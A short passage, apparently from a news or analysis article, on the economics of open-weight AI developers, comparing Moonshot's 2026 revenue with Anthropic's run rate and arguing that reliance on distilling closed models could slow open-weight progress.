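Open-weight developers also have to pay for training, and few of the people who download a model pay them anything. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, less than 1% of Anthropic's run rate at the end of May. Chinese laboratories can draw on state-backed investment funds and government computing vouchers, which makes them less dependent on sales. But if they also rely heavily on distilling closed models, weakening the incentive to build those expensive models would eventually slow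 the open-weight ones too.
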